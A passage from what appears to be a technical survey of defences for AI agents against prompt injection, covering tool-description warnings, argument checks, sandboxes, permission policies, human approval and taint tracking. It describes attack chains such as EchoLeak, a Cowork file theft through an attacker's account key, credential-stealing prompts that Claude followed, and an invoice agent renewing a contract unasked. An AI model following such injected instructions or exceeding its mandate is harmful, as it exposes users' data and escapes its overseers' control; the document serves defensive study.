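In the same tests, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. Seven months later, attacks succeeded against newer Claude models in nearly every coding scenario. Gray Swan had trained a better attacker by then, and the scenarios may have differed too, so the change probably doesn't mean the models had become worse. A score of zero shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

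Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If 10,000 agents read the same planted instruction and each has a 0.1% chance of following it, ten will follow it on average. Many of those agents run the same model, so their outcomes would be closely linked, and the actual number could be zero or several thousand.

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. David C likewise advises operators to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it at an early stage. This is good advice for an agent that only its owner can run, but an attacker can subscribe to a popular model or install an open-source agent, practise in private, and approach the victim only once the attack works reliably.

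### Rules and warnings that the model reads

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt, such as an order to fetch only certain addresses. The model receives the rule and the attack in the same text, so an attacker can write something that counters the rule. In the TicketOracle experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, one model accepted a claim in a concert review that the list of permitted addresses had changed.

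Marking outside text as data helps, but it has the same limit. David C cites Microsoft's finding that several ways of marking it make injection harder, and notes that even wrapping it in XML tags can be useful. He is more doubtful about filters that look for telltale phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an instruction. A prompt rule is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to add and may stop a crude attack, but it should not be the only protection for data the attacker wants.

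Such rules can also go in the description that comes with every MCP tool, which the model reads before deciding whether and how to call the tool. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (July 2026), researchers at Tongji University tested whether better descriptions could protect vulnerable servers. They first collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 servers. About 65% stated only what the tool does, and 7% included security guidance.

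The researchers also gathered 53 reported flaws in 45 servers. Forty-three were taint-style flaws, and 27 of those were command injection. Fixing a flaw took 37 days on average and changed about 200 lines of code. Four of the 41 fixes they could examine left the flaw exploitable.

Their system, SpellSmith, leaves the server's code alone and works in three steps:

1. It reads a tool's name, description and list of arguments, and estimates which sensitive operations the tool can perform and which arguments could carry an attacker's text.
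2. It rewrites the description to name those dangers and to state which requests the model should refuse.
3. Before a tool call runs, it asks the model to look again at the user's request, the chosen tool and the arguments, and to refuse or revise anything unsafe. It may repeat this after a call if the result could affect later ones.

The researchers wrote 792 attack prompts based on the reported flaws and tried them on GPT-4o. They compared SpellSmith's descriptions with the originals, with a general warning about taint-style flaws, and with a warning about the wrong flaw. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

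| Warning in the tool's description | Without the second look | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 9.09% | 0.13% |

With every part of SpellSmith switched on, only one of the 792 prompts worked. Most of the reduction came from the second look, which cut the success rate to about 3% even with the original descriptions. A false but specific warning protected the tools better than a true but general one. The researchers conclude that identifying the right risk makes the guidance more precise, and the figures support a small benefit from doing so. But much of the effect may occur because any specific-sounding warning makes the model reluctant to use the tool.

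The study reports no test on harmless requests. A model that refused every call would have scored zero, the best possible result. Without measuring how many ordinary tasks fail, we can't tell whether the descriptions made the model better at distinguishing harmful calls from harmless ones or just less useful.

The experiments also tested only attacks in the user's own prompt, so they do not show how well the warnings would work against instructions in a web page or file. The introduction describes SpellSmith as effective across diverse models, but the reported experiments use only GPT-4o.

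The paper also presents warnings in descriptions as an alternative to patches, with comparable effectiveness at lower cost. Its experiments don't test that comparison, because they never run the attack prompts against patched servers. The four failed fixes show how often repairs failed, not how often attacks succeeded. A correct patch blocks the flaw for every caller and every model, while a warning depends on each new model heeding it. Descriptions make more sense as a stopgap for the weeks before a patch arrives, or for people who rely on a server whose code they cannot change.

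### Checks at the tool boundary

A check inside the tool runs after the model has chosen its action, so it doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text was. How much it protects depends on what the tool accepts. MCP tools declare the type of each argument, but a type such as "text" excludes very little. Restricting an argument to a number within a range, or to one of five named options, leaves an attacker far fewer values to use.

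The Tongji researchers give the example of Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to plain text. One of its tools took an address, and the server checked little more than that the address was not empty, which allowed SSRF (CVE-2025-5276). The maintainer then restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses and blocked private network ones. A user pointed out that the new check could be bypassed in all the ways already known to work against the project it was based on.

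Checking the text of an address is difficult because the check has to recognise every way of writing the same destination. The tool should instead resolve the address to the numeric address where the request would go, compare that with what it permits, and then connect to the address it checked. Tools need to handle paths the same way, as the repaired Git server now does.

Commands cause similar trouble. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes flaws in three popular agents, which it leaves unnamed while the vendors respond. Agents often search and edit files by running established programs such as find, grep and git. A developer may approve these programs because they seem harmless, but some of their options do far more than the developer had in mind. An attacker who controls an argument can use an approved program for another purpose,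 as happened with the Git server's comparison tool.

Trail of Bits recommends combining argument separation with sandboxing. Argument separation means that the developer fixes the options in advance and passes the model's text in a position where the program can read it only as a value. This is the closest command-line equivalent of a parameterised query. It works only with programs that respect the separation, which is one reason to use a sandbox as well.

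The safest database tool is a narrow one, such as a tool that takes an order number and runs a query the developer wrote, so an attacker has no SQL to change. A tool that runs queries written by the model has to rely on the database account's permissions.

Text that the model writes for people also needs a check, and the right check depends on where the text is going. Encoding a reply for a web page stops a browser from running it as code but does not protect a command line, where different characters are dangerous. A single filter on all of the model's output cannot suit every destination, so each component that receives the output has to apply its own check.

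A correctly formatted order number can still belong to somebody else, so the tool also needs an authorisation check to confirm ownership, which the shop chatbots lacked.

| What the model supplies | Check in ordinary code | What an attacker can still get |
|---|---|---|
| One of several options | Reject anything not on the list | The wrong option |
| A file path | Resolve it, then confirm that it lies in a permitted folder | Any file in that folder |
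| A web address | Resolve it, then compare it with permitted destinations | A request to any permitted destination |
| An argument for a command | Pass it separately from the options | Any file or term that the program accepts as a value |
| A record number | Confirm that the logged-in user may use that record | An unwanted action on the user's own record |
| A reply to the user | Encode it for the page | A false statement that the user believes |

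### Allowlists and blocklists

Developers can write most of these checks as an allowlist of what is permitted or a blocklist of what is forbidden. If they forget a legitimate value in an allowlist, a user's request fails and somebody complains, but if they forget a dangerous value in a blocklist, everything appears to work until an attacker finds it. Semantic Kernel's developers learned this when they replaced most of their blocklist with lists of permitted syntax and functions.

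Command filters are especially hard to get right. *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI surveyed eleven agents and found that attackers could get past the command filters in ten of them.

An allowlist can fail too, usually because an entry permits more than it appears to. The exploits in the Trail of Bits cases used programs on a list of safe commands, and EchoLeak used the Teams domain, which was on a list of safe image sources. The list also needs maintenance. ForcedLeak worked because a permitted domain had expired and was for sale. Developers should check what an attacker could do with each entry and remove entries the agent no longer needs.

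Stricter interfaces can also block legitimate tasks, as some did in Yang and Hu's study. A coding agent's shell has to run programs its developer has never heard of, so a list of allowed programs strict enough to be safe would make the agent nearly useless.

Blocklists are still useful as alarms. When a tool rejects a path outside its folder or an address on the internal network, the cause is probably a bug or an attack, and an ordinary user will seldom trigger several such rejections in a row. Logging them takes little extra work and gives the operator the early warning that David C recommends.

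### Valid calls that serve the attacker

The recruiter's system could pass every check described so far. Suppose its tool accepts only "interview" or "reject" and confirms that the recruiter may decide on this candidate. If the hidden line in the CV makes the model choose "interview", the tool records the decision correctly, because the input is valid and the recruiter has the right permissions.

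The same is true of a payment to an attacker's account, or an email that sends private notes to a stranger. Business rules can limit the harm. For example, a refund tool can reject amounts above the original price, and a mail tool can block recipients outside the company. These rules are worth writing because they hold whatever the model does, but an attacker can still request a full refund or send an email to someone inside the company.

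Anthropic's tool-call classifier is meant to cover this gap by assessing whether an action is appropriate. It can flag what a fixed rule would miss, such as an email unrelated to the user's request. But it too is a trained model with an error rate, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past it.

A more dependable check would need a record of who wrote the text behind each argument, which data-flow labels provide. A mail tool could then refuse a recipient whose address came from a stranger's message. Labels would not be enough in the recruiter's case, because even a fair score has to depend on what the candidate wrote. The recruiter could have the model summarise CVs and leave the decision to a person, though a hidden instruction could still slant the summary.

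## Sandboxes and permissions

If an injected instruction gets past both the model and the tool's own checks, the damage depends on what the software carrying it out can access. Semantic Kernel's search filter could start any program on the host because it ran in the agent's own process. If that process had been unable to open the user's files, start other programs or use the network, an attacker could have used the same flaw to do little more than disrupt a hotel search. Such limits also work against undiscovered flaws because they don't depend on recognising the attack.

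### What a sandbox has to confine

A sandbox for an agent has to control five things:

- Files: reading them can expose secrets, and writing them can plant settings or scripts that another program later runs.
- Processes: the limits have to apply to every program the agent starts, and to whatever those programs start in turn.
- Network destinations: these include services inside the company's network and the cloud metadata address, as well as sites on the internet.
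- Credentials: a program can find keys in files, in environment variables and in the stored logins of other software.
- Channels across the boundary: shared folders, file-transfer functions and connections to outside programs can all carry data in or out.

A gap in one sandbox restriction can undo the others. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any login keys it can read. Without file limits, it could alter system files to get network access. Access to a powerful program outside the sandbox can be worse than either gap. For example, a sandboxed command that can reach the control socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively has access to the whole host.

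### Three kinds of boundary

Operating-system restrictions block specific actions by a program that otherwise runs normally on the user's machine. A container gives a program its own view of files and the network, but usually shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine (VM) runs a second operating system with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host.

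Anthropic has a product of each kind, which Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares.

| Boundary | Where it is used | What it stops in a chain | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Shell commands in Claude Code and Codex | Changes outside the project, and connections to unapproved sites | Damage inside the project, and any tool that runs outside the restrictions |
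| Container | Code that Claude runs for the claude.ai chat service; the cloud version of Codex | Access to the user's own computer | Theft of or damage to anything inside the container |
| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work | Access to the host's other files, even if an attacker controls the system inside | Damage to shared folders, and data sent to permitted sites |

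None of these boundaries prevents an agent from misusing an account the user has connected. If injected text causes the agent to send private notes from the user's mailbox or make a harmful change to a repository it may edit, the service receives a properly authorised request. EchoLeak would have worked even if Microsoft had isolated Copilot perfectly, because the employee's own browser sent the data out.

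Claude Code and Codex both sandbox commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but their defaults differ. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with the network off and lets commands write only inside the project. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. Commands can then write to the project and a temporary folder, and the list of permitted domains starts empty. By default, commands can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold login keys. The user can block home folders with a single setting that leaves the project readable, or write rules for particular files and folders.

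Claude Code users can also have less protection than they expect. The program runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, and the model may retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Anthropic provides settings that disable both behaviours, and anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should use them.

Both products now protect some of the files that made earlier attacks possible. Codex makes its own configuration folder and the project's Git folder read-only. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings, Git's configuration, and the settings folders of common code editors. A sandboxed command therefore could not turn off approval prompts the way GitHub Copilot once could. However, Claude Code's file-editing tools run outside this sandbox and follow separate permission rules.

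MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points) also run outside the built-in sandbox, with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its standalone sandbox software. This would have limited the damage from GitSpawn, where the harness itself started the attacker's command.

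A boundary around the whole process doesn't protect anything inside it. OpenAI warns that if a user runs Codex in a development container and switches off its inner sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

Network rules can also block the kind of request that TicketOracle's assistant made to an internal service. By default, Codex blocks private and local addresses even if a permitted name leads to one. Claude Code's proxy, the program that relays sandboxed commands' network traffic, refuses permitted names that lead only to the user's own machine or the cloud metadata address. But it allows permitted names that lead to other machines on the company's network. This is convenient for developers, but the company has to choose those names carefully.

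These comparisons are possible because both companies publish the details. Willison (2026) complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

### Ways out of an intact sandbox

An outside report to Anthropic described how an attacker could steal files from Claude Cowork without breaking out of its virtual machine. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which the product must contact to work.

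Anthropic had thought of its list of permitted domains as a list of safe destinations, but it now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. The Teams service in EchoLeak illustrates the same point. The fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's own token. The check had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

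A broad entry such as github.com is riskier still, since anyone can open an account there and receive data. Claude Code's proxy also allows or blocks connections based on the host name a program gives it and, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A program that gives a false host name may therefore be able to reach a host that is not on the list.

Anthropic says the established parts of its sandboxes, such as the hypervisors, have held up, and the component that failed in the Cowork case was a filter it had written itself. Semantic Kernel's file-transfer flaw fits this pattern, because Microsoft's helper function on the host undid the protection of a sound container. Two companies' experience does not prove a rule, but it suggests that reviewers should look hardest at the custom code that connects a sandbox to everything else.

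Configuration files caused another group of failures. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository whose settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the attacker's command. Anthropic responded by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the project, though a similar fix for the GitSpawn flaw did not last.

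Users can also introduce an attack themselves by running a prompt someone sends them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to run in Claude Code and presented it as a routine request from a colleague. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed those instructions in 24 of 25 attempts. Because they appeared to come from the user, the model had little basis for refusing them. Anthropic therefore concludes that only limits on file and network access would have helped.

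The researchers then posted the working prompt on Slack for discussion, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Isolation also makes monitoring harder for defenders. Companies often install software that monitors the programs on each computer, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but does not replace live monitoring.

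### Permissions for an unpredictable program

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. This is easier for a conventional program, whose developer can list in advance the files and services it uses. The permissions an agent needs depend on the user's request and on what the agent finds while working. If an administrator grants every permission the agent might need, an attacker who takes control of the agent can use all of them.

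OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, so the renewal passes every check. But renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. No attacker is involved in this example, but an injected instruction could exploit the same gap.

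OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before a person or another system must make an independent decision. An administrator can do this without predicting the agent's next step. For example, if the agent can prepare a payment but a separate system must release it, the most serious thing the agent can complete is a bad draft payment.

Narrow tools reduce this worst case. Developers can replace a general database tool with one that reads a few tables through a read-only account, and they can let a coding agent propose changes but not merge them. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. But an agent with read-only access can still leak secrets, such as the customer records it summarises, if it has any way to send data out.

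OpenAI applies the same idea to the shell commands that Codex runs for its own employees (OpenAI, 2026). Codex can view pull requests or inspect a server's status without approval, but company rules can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Codex also needs approval to contact an unfamiliar domain, and employees can't override company-enforced settings. OpenAI recommends narrow command rules rather than broader access for the agent.

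Removing unused tools takes less effort than any of these measures. Microsoft closed the file-transfer flaw mainly by removing the function from the list of tools the model could call. Companies need to review their own tool lists regularly because an update may add a write function to a connector that was read-only when they approved it. OpenAI advises companies to block such new functions until someone has reviewed them. It also advises testing tools in combination, as Cyata did with the Git server, since access to private data and a way to send messages can each be acceptable alone but risky together.

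Credentials should expire quickly and work only for one task. OpenAI proposes giving each task a token that records who requested the task and what it may do, and exchanging that token for a short-lived credential each time the agent needs a service. An attacker who steals such a credential has little time to use it. The Cline attacker apparently had at least eight days to use a long-lived publishing token.

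Agents are safer when they never hold secrets. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. A prompt injection therefore can't make the agent leak them, although a malicious package could still steal them during installation.

Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of the real key, and its proxy inserts the key into requests to approved sites. A hijacked command then can't copy the key to another machine, but it can still use the key through the proxy for as long as it runs.

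Companies also have to decide whose identity an agent uses. OpenAI says an agent needs its own, so that a company can see what the agent did and cut off its access without affecting the user's. Anthropic is less certain, and expects that agents may end up with a mixture of their own permissions and the user's. A separate identity is better for logging and for stopping an attack, but it can recreate the confused deputy problem if a service checks only the agent's permissions. For example, an employee could ask an agent with broad access for everyone's salaries and get records the employee isn't allowed to see. The service should check that both the agent and the user have permission to see the record.

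Stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate steps, and OpenAI warns that either can fail even if the other succeeds. A service may keep accepting the agent's token after the task has ended, and work already under way may continue after someone revokes the token.

### Progent's changing policies

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) try to fit an agent's permissions to its task as the task develops. A policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and the arguments it may receive. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the list and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the tools return results.

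Injected text can also mislead the model that proposes policy changes, so Progent checks each change. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning the old policy already allowed everything the new one does. Progent applies narrowings automatically. A change that adds permissions is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be true together, compares the two policies, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the comparison.

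In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail and using Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts Slack messages to that recipient. This is a narrowing, so Progent applies it immediately.
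4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for this and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

The solver can't distinguish the legitimate expansion in step 2 from the malicious one in step 4 because both come from text in an email. It only ensures that neither takes effect unnoticed.

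Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with instructions planted in the data, and ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Model running the agent | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
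| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The Progent paper reports that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, with a marginal drop for some models. During attacks, agents completed more of the user's tasks with Progent. A simpler defence that removed whole tools in advance did worse than Progent in both cases, because it had to either block a tool or allow every use of it.

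Progent approved all expansions automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user, so its guarantee that permissions never grow without approval had no practical effect on the results. The low rates mainly show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies even when its input contained hostile text. That is encouraging, but it depends on a model's judgement, which Progent was supposed to avoid.

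Shi and colleagues also compared other ways of handling expansions on AgentDojo. Refusing all of them gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, but would have stopped the agent at step 2 of Alice's task. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though this result depends on the reviewer paying attention. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had relatively little to read.

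*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that hostile tool results might cause an update to relax the rules. The solver addresses the second objection only if somebody refuses bad expansions. In one test, hand-written rules did better than the first objection suggests and reduced the attack rate on ASB to zero, though the researchers who wrote them knew the benchmark well.

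Both benchmarks concern the misuse of tools that work correctly, so they don't measure how well Progent would protect a flawed one. Progent could still help in some cases. A policy that permits a hotel search only for "Paris" would block the strange city name used to exploit Semantic Kernel, if the attack came from a planted document. If the attacker is the user, as in most of the TicketOracle tests, the model writes the policy from the attacker's request. An operator would then need fixed rules for all users, which Progent supports and prioritizes over the task's policy.

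Progent also checks only tool calls. EchoLeak put the stolen data in an image address in Copilot's reply, and DeepSeek's reply contained a script. Neither step involved a tool call that Progent could have blocked.

### Simple rules tested on documented chains

Few companies will write a policy for every tool argument, so several people have proposed quick rules for designers. Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect secrets and send them out, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

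Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two* points out that Willison's trifecta covered only data theft. The rule's main addition is to cover changes an agent makes, since deleting a database can do great harm without sending any data out.

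Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's email. It could process mail only from trusted senders (B and C), or work in a test environment with no real data (A and C). Alternatively, it could read all mail but send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft (A and B). An agent can switch pairs during a session. For instance, it might research a topic on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

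*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) comes from OWASP, a community organisation known for its lists of common software risks. It sets out ten categories, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and unexpected code execution. It links most categories to an incident and places EchoLeak under goal hijacking. The categories are useful for a checklist, but placing an attack under one of them can hide a chain, since EchoLeak also needed a faulty link filter and an overly permissive Teams service.

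The list also introduces "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, by also limiting what it may decide to do alone.

The table applies each rule to chains from earlier sections, based on what the designers could have known at the time.

| Chain | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Least agency |
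|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, if the designers had counted loading an image as communication | Yes, on the same condition | Doubtful, since Copilot's job was to search both mail and files |
| GitHub Copilot's approval setting | Not if the designers had removed only outside communication | Yes, if every file edit had needed approval | Yes, by keeping settings out of the agent's reach |
| Git and filesystem servers | Not if the user had removed only outside communication | Yes, if every file write had needed approval | Yes, by removing one of the servers |
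| Cline's issue sorter | Only if applied to the whole pipeline | Only if applied to the whole pipeline | Yes, since sorting issues needs few privileges |
| Shop chatbots | Only if a reply to the customer counts as communication | Only if a reply to the customer counts as communication | Yes, by limiting searches to the customer's own orders |
| Semantic Kernel's hotel search | No | No | No |

These rules fail most clearly for the hotel agent. It held ordinary hotel records and had one search function, so a designer would have found at most one of the three properties. The flaw in the filter then let the attacker run code on the host, which provided the rest. All these rules are based on what an agent's tools are supposed to do, so they work better against misuse of a tool than against a conventional flaw that lets the tool do something else.

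EchoLeak has a milder form of the same problem. Microsoft had tried to remove external links from Copilot's replies, so in theory the product may have had no way to send data out. In its travel assistant example, Meta recommends the more specific control of refusing web addresses that the agent has constructed. Applying this control to image addresses would have blocked EchoLeak.

Meta also says that an injection will have "no meaningful impact" on an agent without access to sensitive data or systems. That is true only if the agent stays isolated from them. A research agent that can request any web address has properties A and C, but if it runs inside a company's network, an SSRF flaw can also give it access to private systems. The phishing exercise at Anthropic exposed a similar weakness in trusting the user's input, because the user had pasted in text written by someone else.

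Meta acknowledges that the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it. The rule is most useful early, when a team is deciding which accounts to connect. If a developer notices at that stage that a planned agent will read strangers' issues, hold a publishing key and run commands, the design is still easy to change.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points at which an agent platform lets outside software enforce a policy, so a company can apply the same policy to agents from several suppliers. OWASP (2026) announced the standard's donation in September. The standard could make rules like Progent's easier to adopt, but someone would still have to write good rules.

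### What a person approves

The Rule of Two relies on human approval for any agent that needs all three properties. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval, so the 93% is not an error rate, and nobody reports how often users approved an attack. But someone who has approved dozens of routine requests is poorly prepared to notice a malicious one.

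According to Anthropic, experienced users approve an agent's actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often. This style of supervision may catch an agent that is drifting off course over several minutes, but it gives little protection against a single command that leaks a key.

The wording of the approval request also matters. In Snyk's attack on the cloud server, the user had to spot a second command in the call. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar service. A request that reads "send 400 customer records to an address outside the company" is much easier to judge than a line of code. The software that writes this description must not take it from the model, which an attacker may control.

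Some users can't judge an approval request, however carefully they read it. Anthropic expects developers to understand shell commands but doesn't expect office workers to, so it gave Cowork a virtual machine instead of relying on approval for each command.

Both companies now let a second model handle many approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure covers mistakes by an overeager agent, so it does not show how well the classifier would perform against an attacker. Anthropic describes the classifier as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

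Codex's optional reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. It refuses actions it considers a critical risk, and allows high-risk ones only if there is enough evidence that the user authorised them. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run. This default is sensible because an attacker could otherwise benefit from making the reviewer fail.

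Removing a permission protects better than requiring approval, even from a careful person. An attacker can ask again with better wording, wait until the user is in a hurry, or attack the approval step itself, as Rehberger did with Copilot and Manifold Security did with forged clicks. None of these methods works if the agent has no tool or credential for the action. Approval is therefore best kept for rare decisions that depend on circumstances, such as releasing a large payment. Designers should remove the permission for any action that should never be approved.

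### The cost in usefulness

Agents are useful partly because they can do things their developers did not plan for, and tight limits remove some of that usefulness. Anthropic says a coding agent is of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network. As agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, Anthropic also considers what would be lost by not deploying them when it makes decisions about risk. Meta accepts that some popular uses won't fit its rule, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions.

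Sandboxes can interfere with ordinary development tools. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, most database programs can't connect from it, and on macOS Git can't connect either when it uses a common type of login. Developers usually work around this by listing such commands as exceptions, which then run with the user's full access. Each exception is reasonable to the developer who needs it, but a sandbox with a long list of exceptions may provide little protection.

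Cowork's agent originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user could not ask the agent what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to communicate with databases on the host. Anthropic thinks moving the agent weakened security only minimally, since the code it runs is still confined. Moving the MCP servers weakened it more, because a flaw in one can now affect the user's computer directly.

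OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards unsupervised tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 274 papers, found that stronger defences consistently made agents slower and used more computation, and that no single type of defence did well on every measure.

A firm boundary can also make an agent more useful. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84% because commands inside it could run without asking, so developers could leave the agent to work for longer. This works best for tasks that need many tools but few secrets. A developer who wants an agent to use Docker freely, for example, can give it a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the project, no publishing keys and access to only a few websites. The agent can then break almost anything in that machine, and the developer reviews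 the finished change before it goes anywhere else.

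## Tracking untrusted data through an agent

Taint tracking labels untrusted data where it enters a program, copies the label to everything the program computes from that data, and checks for the label before a sensitive operation. In an agent that sends mail, it records whether the address on an outgoing message came from the user or from a stranger's web page. A sandbox can restrict the mail tool to the company's server, and permissions can restrict it to one mailbox, but neither records where the address came from. A language model makes the copying step difficult.

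### How a label moves through a program

Suppose an online shop has a page where visitors can look up an order:

1. A visitor types an order number. The program stores it in a variable called `number`, and the tracker labels `number` untrusted. The form is the source.
2. The program joins `number` to a fixed piece of SQL and stores the result in `query`. The fixed piece is trusted but `number` is not, so the tracker labels `query` untrusted as well.
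3. The program copies `query` into `request`, and the label goes with it.
4. The program tries to send `request` to the database, which is the sink. The tracker finds the label and blocks the call.
5. The developer adds a check after step 1 that accepts only six digits and then removes the label. The lookup now works.

The tracker trusts the check in step 5 completely. If the check accepted quotation marks, the tracker would let an SQL injection through.

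Data can also influence a program that never copies it. If the shop's program cancelled an unrelated order whenever a visitor's number began with 9, the cancellation would contain nothing the visitor typed, although the visitor caused it. Researchers call copying an explicit flow and this kind of influence an implicit flow. Many practical trackers control only explicit flows, because controlling both would block too much ordinary work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, as examples.

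### Why a model loses the labels

A tracker can follow `number` because the program's code shows every assignment. A model takes in a long text and produces another, and nothing in the output shows which parts of the input affected it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three ways this defeats a tracker that looks for exact copies of the input.

The model may paraphrase data instead of copying it. In one test, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note and put it in a memo. The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating the note's sentences.

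The model may also act on text without copying it. If a web page falsely reports that a hotel has closed, an agent might cancel the user's booking there, and the cancellation would contain only the user's own booking number. (The main example that Cai and colleagues give is less clear-cut. A poisoned search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside address, but that address appears in both the search result and the tool call.)

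Finally, the agent may store the text and use it in a later session. In another test, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to memory, then includes it in a report three days later. If the memory stored only the text, the agent no longer has the label when it writes the report.

A tracker can avoid all three problems by labelling everything the model produces after it has read anything untrusted. This rule doesn't depend on finding a copy, and it works across sessions if the memory stores labels too. But it causes what researchers call label creep. After an agent has read one stranger's email, every later tool call carries the label, even those unrelated to the email.

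Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, as Progent's designers did, to measure how blanket labels and rules that block sensitive calls affect an agent's ordinary tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of these tasks across the benchmark's four areas without the restrictions and 42% with them. Its completion rate in the Slack area fell from 93% to 20%, because many Slack tasks involve reading something and then posting a message.

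### Two models instead of one

In April 2023 Simon Willison proposed a dual-model pattern that keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary code stores the summary under a name. The privileged model never reads the summary, but it can use that name to have the program display it.

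An instruction hidden in the email can therefore corrupt the summary but can't determine which tool the agent calls. The program's structure provides this protection, so it does not depend on a model detecting an attack.

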